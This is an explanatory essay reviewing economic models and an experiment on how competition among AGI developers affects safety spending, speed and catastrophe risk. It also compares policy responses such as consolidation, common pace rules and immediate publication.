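Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

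When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe costs it 100, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, reaching AGI first is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If extra competition raises the chance to 60 percent, winning is worth 40 − 60 = −20, and the firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But if an equally careless rival wins, the firm expects to lose 60, so winning still leaves it 40 better off. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate".

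Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. But when the number of firms is above a critical level, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically modeled a race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and developers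 that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. In this model, a developer accepts one more month of delay only if a month's delay by the whole industry would lower the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures the loss from waiting. A developer that delays alone bears the full loss from its delay but removes only 1/N of the hazard that would disappear if everyone delayed, so r becomes Nr. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, N − 1 is the number of rivals, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

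With three developers, Gan set r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives a hurdle of 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month. A common rule limits every developer's pace, so no developer moves ahead or falls behind, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle is then only r, or 0.25 percent a month.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
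|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These probabilities illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore assumes a fast race and cannot be evidence that one is happening. If the assumed probability is 25 percent rather than 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. No value of κ produces the assumed race if the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent.

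The common rule in this model almost stops capability research, partly because Gan leaves out revenue from customers, so developers lose only time by slowing down. A real developer whose models improved more slowly could lose sales that it needs to pay its bills. But Gan also leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe, and including them would strengthen the case for delay.

### Does each extra developer add danger?

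In the table, Gan divides a fixed industry hazard among the developers, so an extra developer raises the risk only by making each of them race harder. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard, the hurdle peaks at about 8.3 percent with three developers, then falls to about 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Each developer may therefore spend less of its compute on research as others join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because there are more sources of danger. At an unchanged pace, a fourth developer would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 84 percent.

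Polborn, one of the three economists behind the fixed-pool model, had earlier reached a different conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that developers choose how tightly to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. Only the least restricted AI matters for safety, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers end up equally lax, at a level that depends on the developer that most wants to win.

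In this model, developers are most reckless when there are two of them. A single developer would be more careful, and competitors beyond the second reduce the recklessness because slightly looser restrictions are less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals. But under Polborn's equilibrium condition, two is the worst number only if the most reckless developer would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain three times as much as it would lose, the worst number would be three.

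In all the models, one secure developer would be more careful than two rivals, but the models differ on whether four would be more careful than five. The effect of an extra developer depends on whether it adds its own hazard, whether it takes resources from the others, and how much a small lead matters in a crowded race.

### When developers can watch each other

In Gan and Polborn's model, developers choose once, without reacting to their rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop, after which they can't restart. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

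If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop somewhere between two bounds. The lower bound is the point where a monopolist would stop. The upper bound is the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was, so each can stop there knowing that the other will follow. In one numerical example, the accumulated chance of catastrophe is about 44 percent at the lower bound and about 78 percent at the upper.

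If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain, although there may be other equilibria in which both stop.

Trust matters too, because a firm may fear that its rival will never stop. In another of their examples, both firms would like to stop at once. If each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, they race until catastrophe in every equilibrium. Above about 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible. These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous. Faster news about a rival can also make it harder for the firms to stop together, because each is more tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other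 has stopped.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and at high levels it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race constantly. The firms consider only their own profits, so they might race despite a risk that is small for them but unacceptable to the public. Cooperation is harder if firms can hide their most capable models for a while before releasing them.

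### What developers and experimental subjects do

Developers have described their position in similar terms. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei added that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. In September he called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's October share-sale filing to mean that the company would not slow down alone.

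These statements fit the models, but they are weak evidence. A developer that did not want to slow down could say the same thing with little risk of having to act on it, since its rivals are unlikely to agree soon.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development might lose everything. That chance rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90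 percent, depending on the group.

The two main predictions failed. Participants did not choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. When a participant was level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. When both had just played safe, the odds rose by about a third for each step the participant was behind. This second result was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each participant's first choice.

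The experiment supports the idea that people take risks in response to a rival, but the risk fell only on the person who took it. Neither the experiment nor the developers' statements isolate the effect of the number of developers, because every race in the experiment had two participants and the developers were describing only one industry.

### Fewer developers or a common rule?

Some people propose making the race safer by consolidating AI development into fewer, larger developers. Gan's calculations make it possible to compare consolidation with the alternatives.

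| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three developers race | 75% |
| One of the three slows to the common-rule pace | 57% |
| All three spend 25% of their compute on safety but still race | 54% |
| Two developers race | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |
| Every developer publishes every finding at once | 6% |

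Going from three developers to two achieves about a third as much as the common rule. But this calculation removes the third developer's computers too, whereas a merger would combine them with another developer's. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute. A merged developer with twice the compute would then advance about 41 percent faster if it used the same share for research, which could cancel some of the benefit. Consolidation works better in the fixed-pool model because the remaining firms shift some of the combined resources to safety.

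When one developer slows down alone, it achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. Its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute but keep racing. Slowing down alone looks more promising in the fixed-pool model, where rivals should also slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model with two developers, the rival always responds to a small slowdown by slowing too, but with four, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each developer would be worth without it.

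Immediate publication works as well as a common rule because no developer can get ahead. Everyone's research advances a shared technology, so each developer has reason to consider all the hazard it adds. This requires developers to publish all their research immediately. If they publish late or keep some of it private, they can gain a lead again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the calculation does not include. Like other spillovers, publication would make entry cheaper.

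A common rule would work in theory, but each developer would gain by breaking it. The industry's recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not set one. It is dated 29 September 2026 and was signed by the chip maker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As Gan describes it, they agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. It might lead to more safety work, but in Gan's model developers that use 25 percent of their compute for safety also race harder, putting all the rest into capability research.

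According to Gan, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring thought might raise antitrust concerns. American antitrust authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of banning them automatically. A common rule on pace would be harder to defend than a safety standard because it directly limits competition in research. Gan would distinguish such a rule from an agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A rule set by law would not depend on an agreement among competitors.

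Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, opposes both consolidation and heavy regulation. He argues that a few dominant companies would offer similar products, improve them slowly, gain too much influence over their regulators and control the future of AI. He adds that strict rules could lock in today's methods when newer ones might be safer, and that customers with more choice could favour safer models.

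Customers have reason to avoid a model that might leak their data or make costly mistakes. They have much less reason to pay extra to reduce a shared hazard, because they would get almost the same protection if only other customers paid. Frazier accepts that more frontier developers might make the worst outcomes more likely, but considers stagnation and regulatory capture the more certain harms. His objection is strongest against policies that choose which companies may compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a policy that instead adds a cautious public project as a competitor, which can improve welfare in some circumstances.

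Consolidation may also fail to slow the race if newcomers can still enter. In the free-entry model, a merger that left the remaining firms with profits would attract new firms. In the 1980 patent-race model, even a lone firm overspends to keep outsiders from beating it. The shared hazard would not keep newcomers away either, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they entered. To slow development, consolidation would probably need strong barriers to entry, which would give the remaining developers the lasting profits and influence that Frazier warns about. A common rule that covered newcomers could slow the race without limiting the number of companies.
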